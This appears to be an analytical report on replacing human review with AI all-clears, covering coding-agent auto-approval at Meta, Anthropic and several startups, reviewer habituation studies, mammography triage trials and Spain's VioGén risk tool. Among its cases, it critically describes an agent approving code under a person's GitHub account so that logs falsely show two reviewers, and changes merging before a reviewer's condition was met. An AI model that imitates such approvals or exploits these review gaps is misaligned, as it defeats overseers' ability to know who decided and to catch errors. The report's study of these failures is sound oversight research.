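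But if the physician is there to catch the AI's mistakes, only the 92 decisions in which the AI was wrong matter, and seeing its answer cut physicians' accuracy on these from 52% to 34%. Most human review of agents has this purpose. A company that requires someone to approve an agent's work wants the reviewer to stop bad changes, and agreeing with the agent more often doesn't do that, even if it improves average accuracy.

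The net gain in accuracy doesn't establish a net gain in safety, because none of these studies weighted the answers by the harm they would do. A hospital might accept 23 new errors in exchange for 110 corrections if the new errors are about as serious as the corrected ones, but it shouldn't if the new errors are missed cancers and the corrections mostly concern harmless rashes.

The evidence on effort is more limited. People can save time without becoming less accurate on average, because a quick look is enough whenever the AI is right, and the pathologists' AI was right in almost 98% of cases. Any errors from looking quickly would be in the few cases where it was wrong. But a shorter time doesn't prove that the pathologists looked less carefully. They may also have saved time because a prediction showed them where to begin or settled a doubt.

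A team whose review times haven't dropped can't assume that its reviewers still search the code the agent didn't comment on. In Tufano's experiment, developers spent at least as long with an AI's review as without one, but they spent part of that time reading and verifying its comments, and they commented on fewer parts of the code. The reports on the hiring experiment and Anthropic's trial don't give the time people took over each decision.

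## Records from software teams that rely on agents' reviews

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a company that lets an agent clear real changes doesn't know which ones contain defects. It learns of a missed defect only if something breaks or somebody notices the fault later, so its records are a poor way to measure miss rates. But company records can show how far teams have cut back human review, which changes they trust agents with, and how much people can still learn from the approval log afterwards.

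### How RADAR clears a change

Meta has published results for more than half a million changes that went through RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), its system for merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) say a shortage of reviewers led Meta to build the system. In one year, changes per developer rose 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

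RADAR runs each change through a series of filters. If the change fails any of them, it goes to a human reviewer as usual.

The eligibility filter excludes open-source code, code subject to a US law on financial reporting, and anything that needs an additional review. Eligibility also depends on whether the change came from an engineer, a script that makes the same fixed edit in many places, or RACER, an AI tool that follows preset prompts, called runbooks, to do jobs such as deleting unused code. A runbook's changes can skip human review only if the runbook had no production incidents (failures in the live service), few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers over the previous 60 days. Daily caps of 10 to 2,000 changes stop any one runbook from flooding the system.

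Next comes the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. The threshold depends on the source:

| Source of the change | Risk score needed | Does a language model read it? | If it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted script with fixed edits | None | No | Approved without review |
| Runbook with a strong safety record | Safest 50% | Yes | Merges after a delay |
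| Other runbooks and AI bots | Safest 20% | Yes | Merges after a delay |
| Engineer | Safest 5% by default | Yes | Author can merge at once |

The language model then reads the code itself. It looks for signs of safety, such as formatting, added tests or comment updates, and signs of risk, such as a logic error, a security hole or a high complexity rating. The change passes if every part of it fits a safe category, the model finds no sign of risk, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes that score 8 or more are defective, so it's hard to say how strict this threshold is.

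Finally, the change has to pass deterministic checks. A person can reject a bot's change during the delay before it merges. An engineer's change normally gets a human review after it merges, but RADAR skips that review too if the change also meets stricter criteria.

Each organization within Meta can adjust the filters. One organization has relaxed the threshold for bots so far that the risk score effectively no longer filters bots' changes, and the organization relies on the language model's verdict instead.

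### What the incident rate can and can't show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

This doesn't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In a hypothetical example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the ones that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before anybody had reviewed either. RADAR's other filters also select low-risk changes, such as deleting unused code or rewording a comment, which seldom take down a service regardless of who reviews them.

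The low rate is still good evidence that the selection works. Suppose one in 1,000 of Meta's other changes causes an incident. At one fiftieth of that rate, RADAR's 535,290 changes would cause about 11. Even if human reviewers had caught them all, they would have prevented only one incident for every 50,000 reviews, and Meta probably has better uses for their time. The ratio doesn't show whether those 11 incidents would have happened anyway.

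A footnote in Meta's paper says that domain experts examined every incident, and they apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If so, removing the reviewers caused no extra incidents. But the experts were judging with hindsight, and their finding doesn't cover smaller bugs that somebody later fixed without declaring an incident. For a firmer answer, Meta would need to randomly select some of the changes that pass every filter and send them to human reviewers.

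The choice of denominator also makes RADAR look somewhat safer than it is. Adams and colleagues count reverts and incidents per change reviewed, but RADAR merged only 62% of the changes it reviewed. If all the reverts and incidents came from those merged changes, and the comparison group includes only merged changes, RADAR's true revert rate would be about one half of the comparison group's, and its true incident rate about one thirty-first.

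Meta relaxed one risk threshold during the rollout, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the paper concludes that this did not make the code less safe. But it gives only overall ratios for all 535,290 changes, with no separate figures for before and after Meta relaxed the threshold. The paper also reports a plausible 35% drop in the median time that changes spend in review, but the drop of "over 330%" it gives for the time to close a change is impossible, since a 100% drop would bring it to zero.

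### From a warning to a decision

Meta originally developed the Diff Risk Score to let one organization merge low-risk changes during code freezes, when teams normally hold changes back. About 20 features later used the score, including one that recommends reviewers for high-risk changes. Adams and colleagues describe RADAR as a shift from using risk models to inform reviewers about risky changes to using them for action.

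Missing a risky change has worse consequences when a score decides which changes skip review than when it only warns reviewers. In the example above, the score fails to flag 40% of the changes that cause incidents. If it is used only for warnings, these changes still get an ordinary review, and reviewers benefit from the warnings on the other 60%. If a low score lets a change skip review, some of the 40% may get no human review. RADAR reduces this danger by setting much stricter thresholds and adding a language model. But a score that is accurate enough to guide reviewers' attention may still miss too many risky changes to decide which ones skip review, so a team that reuses a score this way should measure its misses again.

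Automation can also weaken the evidence used to justify it. A runbook qualifies for RADAR partly because people rarely reject its changes. Once those changes merge without human review, the rejection rate may stay low only because fewer people are checking them. Incidents and reverts would still expose a serious fault, but only after it had reached the live code.

### Other teams that let agents approve

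PyTorch, an open-source library for machine learning that began at Meta, now has its own version of RADAR, called GreenLight. It lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). When PyTorch (2026) announced the plan in May, it said it aimed to remove friction from changes that are already easy to review, without relaxing the standard for merging. Only maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files would qualify.

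Those maintainers presumably know the code well, since PyTorch trusts them to approve other people's changes to it. But teams usually require a second reviewer because authors overlook their own mistakes, and expertise doesn't entirely prevent that. The AI reviewer replaces the second person, so its value depends on whether it catches what an expert author misses.

Smaller companies have gone further. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe an agent at Vercel, a web hosting company, that reviews and merges most pull requests in a repository containing the company's sign-up flow and customer dashboards. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports that merge time at Customer.io, which makes messaging software, fell from 3.5 hours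 to 33 minutes, and that the first 500 pull requests approved by an AI caused no production incidents.

Zero incidents in 500 changes is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Vercel's repository gets more than 400 pull requests a week. If 58% of them merged without a human reviewer and 0.6% of those caused an incident, Vercel would have more than one incident a week. A company would need several thousand changes without an incident to rule out a rate that most engineers would consider a problem.

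### How the Claude Code team assigns reviewers

When Anthropic launched its review agent in March 2026, it promised that approval would remain a human decision. By October, the team that builds Claude Code no longer required a human to approve every change to the product. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude writes about 90% of the code and that line-by-line human review can't keep up.

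Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without having seen the work that produced it. Once the request is open, several agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. A separate security review follows, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then reads the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly undo a bad change.

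Some parts of the code always need a human approver, including billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure the team's automated checks. paddo (2026) adds in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's commentary on the process, that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. This rule matters less than it might seem, because when the classifier decides that a change needs no human approver, the change doesn't need an agent's approval either. The classifier's decision is then what clears the change, although the log contains no approval by an AI.

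From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of bad changes that got through may still have risen modestly. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes.

Even the fall in the share is hard to attribute to the review process. The mix of changes may have shifted, and the models that write the code may have improved. The team can also deal with a faulty change without reverting it, by merging a fix or switching off the feature. But the team treats both incidents and reverts as guardrails, and its stated goal is for most changes to merge with at most one human in the loop without either rate rising. That human can be the author, so for many changes the only person involved may be the one who asked Claude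 for the code.

Wang calls whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check should catch it. The experiments with planted errors support this, since many people approved things they should have stopped. Human review at Anthropic also seems to have been thin. The company reported that only 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments before it introduced its review agent, compared with 54% afterwards. Many changes may not have needed comments, but a team whose reviewers rarely find anything loses less by removing them.

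To choose the right check, a team needs to know how often each one fails. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewing agents and keeps a change to their prompts, tools or model only if it raises their score. This is a sensible way to measure how often the agents catch failures, but only failures of known kinds.

Review also helps a team understand its own code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. If people read fewer routine changes, they may know less about the code when the classifier sends them a risky one, and their check may be weaker where the team relies on it most.

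paddo's main objection is that every reviewer in the process is Claude, so votes among them are not independent. He had other companies' models review changes that Claude had already reviewed in his own projects. Of 51 such reviews, 29 found a serious bug, including a refund that the software counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

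These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the code had changed after Claude's review. He also didn't compare the second model with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. The log does show that serious bugs remained in real projects after Claude, at medium effort, gave an all-clear.

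Other companies can now buy something similar. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* describes a product that reviews pull requests, handles fixes and applies a team's approval policy. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) dates the product's beta release to the week of November 24.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

Where a team still requires human approval, the reviewer may become less demanding with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in public records of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects from January to July 2025. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests, and divided the reviews into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

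| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The number of comments fell by 22%. The change was smaller when Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews, with approvals rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

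The reviewers may have approved more changes out of habituation, after seeing many acceptable ones, or because they had learned, correctly, that the agents' code deserved more trust. Yu and colleagues favor habituation because the reviewers also commented less, whereas people who had merely learned to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. Comments also tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most.

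But the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers read the code. If the code improved, a careful reviewer would find less to criticize and would approve more often. Approvals also tend to come with fewer comments than requests for changes, so comments would probably fall as approvals rose even if everyone read as carefully as before.

Yu and colleagues ran several checks to narrow down the cause. The pull requests didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't just getting easier work. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which makes a general rise in leniency unlikely. However, these results would also fit justified trust in the agents, since their developers updated all four main agents during 2025.

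The remaining check suggests that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the calendar date, which would be evidence against the explanation that approval rose because the agents improved. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

Developers might also get better code from an agent as they gain experience with it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. With practice, such a developer may learn which tasks the agent handles well and how to describe them, and would then approve more changes because more of them were good.

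Other records suggest that oversight is not declining. In Agarwal's data, the share of merged agent-written changes that nobody had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

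These findings don't strictly contradict Yu's, because more changes may get a review while each review becomes more superficial. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that small choices in the analysis can reverse the results. For instance, agents' changes get independent review either more or less often than human-written changes, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

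Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who mostly said they were selective about AI-written changes. They said they would put effort into a change if it came with a clear rationale, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility for it. People may not act this way when they are busy. In Yu's data, the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, probably because of growing backlogs.

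Habituation is still plausible, because testers in Anthropic's trial with planted commands, where the right answer was known, stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. But Yu's study can't show that reviewers missed more defects, because nobody knows how many defects there were. The study also concerns trust in agents as authors, and it did not measure the effect of showing reviewers another agent's "ready" beside the code, which gives them a further reason to approve.

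### When the log can't show who decided

At Bashi AI, a London startup that makes software for analyzing loans, agents both reviewed code and submitted approvals through a person's account. Its technical lead describes the consequences in *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026). Bashi was preparing for an outside audit of its security controls. To show that it controlled changes to its product, it relied on a rule that someone other than the author had to approve each change.

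Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through his own GitHub account. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests, confirmed that the automated checks had passed, and submitted approvals under his name. From October 3 to 16, 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into its main code, not counting automatic updates. In GitHub's records, every one has an approval from a second account. For 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

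Manji sometimes made the decision himself and had the agent pass it on, and sometimes left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which approvals were which, and GitHub's entry looks the same either way. Nobody can now establish who decided each of the 71 approvals, so they don't prove that 71 changes went unchecked by a person. On 57 of them, the pull request also carried signs that an agent had helped write the code, so an agent may have both written the code and decided to approve it while the log showed two people.

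By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product. Manji expects that an auditor would read the approvals as his own. Separate accounts for agents would show who had submitted an approval, but not whose judgment it reflected.

The other 192 approvals came from the accounts of Bashi's two engineers, but agents influenced some of these too. One engineer has agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides what to post. When asked about reading every changed line, this engineer answered, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." Manji points out that someone who works this way checks what the agent found but may miss problems that the agent missed.

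A detailed written review isn't reliable evidence of human effort either. On October 14, one engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters. The engineer may have studied the changes beforehand, but agents can produce reviews of that length in seconds. If agent-written reviews become more common, comment counts like the ones Yu and colleagues used will be an even weaker measure of human effort.

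Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code they'd been given, such as real data or extreme values. In one case, an engineer ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although the official check had passed. Re-approving a change after an update that didn't alter its content took "close to zero effort" and added almost nothing.

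The log can also leave out part of a human's judgment. Just after the study period, an engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that the software would otherwise accept as valid. GitHub has no category for conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary approvals. The gate counted only the approvals, not the engineer's written condition, and both changes merged through Manji's account before anyone had met it. A request for changes would have blocked the merge.

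Bashi is a single team of three people, and the rule applied to every merge into the main code for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, managed the engineers he surveyed and wrote the paper with Claude's help. He doesn't compare defects in the 71 changes with defects in the others, so the study can't show that the 71 were less safe. But a small sample is enough to establish that a log can satisfy a two-person rule without showing that two people made a decision.

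### Agents that sort bug reports

Agents can also end a check before anyone proposes a change, by deciding which bug reports deserve attention. The maintainers of Astro, an open-source tool for building websites, use agents to sort incoming reports, try to reproduce the bugs and suggest fixes. The user who reported the bug then tests the fix before a maintainer looks at it, according to Latent Space's *pr not welcome*. The number of open reports fell sharply, and the maintainers can now set priorities every week instead of constantly trimming a backlog.

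Asking the user who reported a bug to test the fix is a good check because it doesn't depend on the agent's opinion. The user knows what went wrong and can see whether it still does. But the user can't easily tell whether the fix has broken something else, so a maintainer still has a reason to read the code. And if an agent decides that a report describes normal behavior, or fails to reproduce a real bug, there is no fix to test, and the user has to argue with the verdict or give up.

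The number of open reports falls whether the agent solved a problem or wrongly dismissed it, so the count can't be used to tell the two apart. The most obvious safeguard against a wrong dismissal is that the same user, or another one, will complain again. Security alerts often lack this safeguard because many come from automatic scanners. If an agent wrongly marks one as "no action", no user is waiting for a fix, and the team may not find out unless it reopens some of the closed alerts and checks them itself.

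## AI risk ratings and triage in medicine and policing

Unlike software teams, which may never learn which defects their agents cleared, breast screening programs usually learn about missed cancers, because undetected tumors tend to grow until they cause symptoms. This has let researchers measure what happens when an AI's low rating removes a human check. Police in Spain have relied on risk ratings since 2007, but the evidence about the results is much weaker.

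The two breast-screening systems are neural networks that learned from mammograms (breast X-rays) and output a score. VioGén, the Spanish police system, applies a fixed formula to the answers on a form. None of the three is an agent built on a language model. Each does one narrow task, so their error rates can't be used to estimate how often a coding agent is wrong. They are still relevant to coding agents because they show how people behave once a low rating means less checking, and what it takes to find out whether checking less was safe.

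### One reader or two

In many screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, but they still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives detection rates of about 70–72% for the German double-reading program between 2011 and 2016.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which scans need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software rated each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model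 for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. A score below 10 was therefore an all-clear that removed one of the two human readings, but a radiologist still read every scan.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Sending every scan to a single reader would have cut it by about half, so the large majority of scans must have had only one reader. Detection still rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

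A higher detection rate doesn't rule out harm from low scores, because it counts only the cancers that radiologists found. To check for missed cancers, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If the single readers had wrongly cleared many low-scored scans, more women in the AI group would have been diagnosed with interval cancers. The count covers cancers missed by both the AI and the radiologist, including any the radiologist missed by looking less closely at a scan because of its low score.

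There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group (about 93 women). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rate 20% or more above the other group's. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% below to 18% above, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that criterion.

Some tumors appear or become visible only after the scan, so not every interval cancer means the all-clear was wrong. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and only 37 scans (31%) showed visible signs of cancer. Random assignment should spread the undetectable tumors evenly between MASAI's two groups, so the comparison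 is still fair, but they make it less sensitive. If 31% of the interval cancers in MASAI's control group were detectable, an 18% rise in the total would mean nearly 60% more detectable cancers missed. The trial's best estimate is a fall, so a rise that large is unlikely, but the confidence interval doesn't exclude it.

Gommers and colleagues also report that the catch rate rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of the rise came from radiologists detecting 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, as interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European expert panel is more optimistic, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

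The Norwegian study of AI versions shows that this kind of triage is weakest on interval cancers, which the program's radiologists had missed at screening. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader, though a second reader might not have caught them either. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers, so the upgrade improved the AI only on cancers that people were already finding.

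### A "normal" tag and a safety net

The PRAIM study tested breast-screening software that shows its all-clears and its flags at different times. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan.

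If the AI is confident that a scan is unsuspicious, it tags the scan "normal" in the worklist, where the radiologist sees the tag before opening the scan. If the AI finds a scan highly suspicious, it shows nothing at first, and the radiologist reads the scan without help. An alert appears only if the radiologist judges the scan unsuspicious. It marks the suspicious area and prompts them to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net. The AI gives no verdict on the remaining scans.

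The safety net runs its check after the radiologist's own, so the radiologist can't skip the search and wait for the AI to point something out. This avoids a problem Alberdi and colleagues found with older marking software, where readers may have taken a missing mark as reassurance. The "normal" tag brings that problem back because it reassures the radiologist before they have looked.

In the AI group, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. The alert appeared for 2,233 of them, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist might have caught some.

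After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The safety net's 204 cancers come to about 0.8 per 1,000, so the flags probably account for most of the gain. The all-clears mainly saved time. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on one with no tag. Some of that gap must be because the scans tagged "normal" were easier to read, but the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group to find out how much.

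The AI also scored the control group's scans, which makes it possible to check whether radiologists found fewer cancers when they worked with the tag:

| Scans that the AI rated "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Share sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Scans per cancer found | about 7,700 | about 4,300 |

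Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in these scans. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. The tag may have made them less careful, though they sent just as many of these scans to a consensus conference, where several radiologists discuss a suspicious case, and careless readers would presumably have sent fewer. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because the numbers of cancers are small. Even if the tag led radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net found far more than that.

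A bigger problem is that radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software. Some worked quickly through the "normal" scans in it, then switched to their usual software for the rest. That moved suspicious scans into the control group and made a raw comparison misleading. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the radiologists involved and the AI's classification. They checked for remaining bias and found no sign of it. The correction works less well for the table above, because a radiologist who noticed something odd in a "normal" scan may have switched software to examine it more closely.

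Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the scans tagged "normal". Detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would fall by 15%. But the calculation subtracts only the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those scans while using the AI. If the tag had already made them less careful, skipping the scans would miss more than 20 cancers that an ordinary reading would find. The paper has no interval cancer results, which needed two to three more years of follow-up, so it can't show how many of the "normal" tags were wrong.

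### How VioGén sets police protection

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police fill in a form with 35 risk indicators, such as threats, access to weapons and controlling behavior. The VioGén system combines the answers and assigns a risk level. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), an assessment by researchers in Valencia, explains that the system doesn't use machine learning for this and that the Interior Ministry keeps the weights secret. Catalonia and the Basque Country use their own tools.

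The level determines which protective measures the police must take and how soon they must reassess the danger. The table combines case numbers from Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, with the deadlines in the current protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025):

| Risk level | Active cases, October 31, 2026 | Time limit between reassessments |
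|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 (83.7%) | 90 days, or 60 if court measures are in force |
| Medium | 16,405 (15.3%) | 30 days |
| High | 1,026 (1.0%) | 7 days |
| Extreme | 20 | 72 hours |

A woman at extreme risk gets police protection around the clock, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Officers can close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they see no objective conditions for another attack. They must first have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed the risk after the court hearing.

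Officers may raise VioGén's rating if they have evidence that the form doesn't cover, but they may not lower it. This rule suits the purpose well, because a rating that is too low can lead to a death, while one that is too high mostly wastes police time.

A low rating can rest on little information. Martínez Garay found that VioGén was more likely to rate a case as having no appreciable risk when the woman had not filed a complaint herself. These women may have been in less danger, or the police may have known less about their situations. Under the protocol, officers should keep "don't know" answers to a minimum, but a reader can't tell from the risk level alone how many they gave.

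### Women harmed after low ratings

In Madrid in 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk. The police accepted the rating and she went home with no further protection, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star. Her husband spent a night in custody and killed her seven weeks later.

Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes the investigation's wider figures, in which about 14% of women rated low risk reported further harm, as did about 8% of those rated negligible, a level below low that VioGén had until 2025. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law describes a sample of 98 women killed between 2010 and 2022, of whom 55 (56%) had been rated negligible or low risk.

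The ratings still have some value. In a study of 407 ordinary cases that Martínez Garay describes, 90% had a negligible or low rating, so the women who were killed were much more likely than others to have had a higher one. But so many women have negligible or low ratings that they still made up most of those killed in the sample.

Killings are also extremely hard to predict. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 747* counts 247 women killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026) reports that the system has rated more than 800,000 women, so roughly three in 10,000 were later killed. Martínez Garay argues that no rating system could reduce the number of killings to zero, and that any attempt to catch these cases will produce many false alarms.

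The errors may not affect women born abroad and women born in Spain equally. By the end of 2021, police had closed 669 cases per 10,000 women born abroad and 218 per 10,000 women born in Spain. Surveys suggest that violence by partners is about twice as common among women born abroad, which explains some of this threefold gap but perhaps not all. Martínez Garay treats the result as a reason to investigate, since the ministry doesn't publish the data needed to settle the question.

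### What has changed since

In 2019, the ministry added a second scale that uses 13 of the same 35 indicators to estimate the risk of very serious or lethal violence. If this scale gives a warning, VioGén automatically raises a low rating to medium or high. Baena reports 14,046 such warnings among active cases in August 2026, so about four in five women rated medium or higher had one. Nobody has published how many of those women would otherwise have been rated low.

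The current version, VioGén-2, came into use in October 2024, and its protocol took effect in mid-2025. A guide from the trade union CCOO notes that the negligible risk level has been removed. The protocol requires officers to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which gives her, as the person who knows the aggressor best, a chance to object. Some complex cases now go through a period of supervision before the police close them.

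For ratings of medium and above, the first reassessment is due within 15 days. A 15-day deadline might have made a difference for Lina, the woman in the BBC's report. She was rated medium in January 2025, when the BBC says follow-up was due within 30 days, and she died about three weeks after going to the police. Her former partner is accused of killing her.

It's too early to say whether the changes have saved lives. Partners or former partners killed 47 women in Spain in 2026 up to November 23, according to Elia. Of these women, 13 had reported abuse and 8 had restraining orders in force. Elia doesn't give the women's risk ratings, and Martínez Garay found that the ministries' statistics on killings left out such ratings.

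### What 95% agreement can mean

The BBC cites a 2014 study in which officers accepted VioGén's rating 95% of the time. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) gives the same figure from a report by Eticas, which audits algorithms. It warns that the report relied on limited data. Critics take the figure as proof that officers defer to the software. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says that some officers follow the software blindly.

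A 95% agreement rate can't establish whether officers investigate each case thoroughly. Suppose 1,000 women get a low rating, 140 of them will suffer further harm, and officers raise 50 of the ratings. Officers who investigate thoroughly might pick 50 of the 140 women in danger, while 50 picked at random would include about seven of them. Agreement is 95% in both cases. The only firm conclusion is that at least 90 of the 140 women keep a low rating.

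Officers also use their own judgment when filling in the form. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay that nearly every item requires some interpretation, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may answer accordingly and then have no reason to change the rating, having already done the checking before it appeared.

Researchers need to know what a person thought before seeing the rating to separate justified agreement from deference, as they did in some of the experiments with doctors. PRAIM's safety net records this during ordinary work. Each alert appeared just after a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious, and the radiologists changed their minds 48% of the time, so they evidently neither obeyed the alerts automatically nor ignored them. Whether they were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts depends on which of those women later developed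 cancer.

No comparable record seems to exist for VioGén. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that researchers "don't have good answers" about how officers use the tool. The ministry has seldom given outside academics access to its data, and nobody has independently audited the algorithm.

### Four points of comparison

| | MASAI | PRAIM | VioGén |
|---|---|---|---|
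| Does the true outcome become known? | Yes, for cancers that appear within about two years | Only after follow-up | Only if the woman reports again or someone kills her |
| Is there a comparison group? | Yes, randomly assigned | Yes, but radiologists chose when to use the AI | One small group, with a built-in bias |
| Can a second signal reopen a cleared case? | Symptoms or the next screening | The safety net can reopen a radiologist's all-clear, but not the AI's | The lethal-violence scale, a reassessment or a new complaint |
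| Does disagreeing with an all-clear cost more than agreeing? | Yes, a recall means more tests | Yes, it can lead to a conference and more tests | Yes, a higher rating obliges the police to do more |

Interval cancers are diagnosed whether or not anyone doubted the AI, so a radiologist's carelessness can't lower the count. VioGén's errors are easier to overlook. Baena cites specialists who estimate that women report only two in ten cases of abuse. A woman who got little help the first time may be less willing to report again, and if she doesn't, the low rating looks correct.

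VioGén's comparison group consists of 194 cases that police had closed without giving protection, although the system had rated them as carrying some risk. The rate of repeat violence in this group was 38.7%, compared with 13.6% among women with protection. Martínez Garay concludes that protection works, while warning that the group is small. The group is also biased, because it includes only cases that police reopened after a new complaint. Even a sound comparison of women with and without protection would not show whether low-rated women get too little of it. Since police could hardly withdraw protection at random, they could test this by giving extra protection to a random sample of low-rated women and seeing whether fewer of them came to harm.

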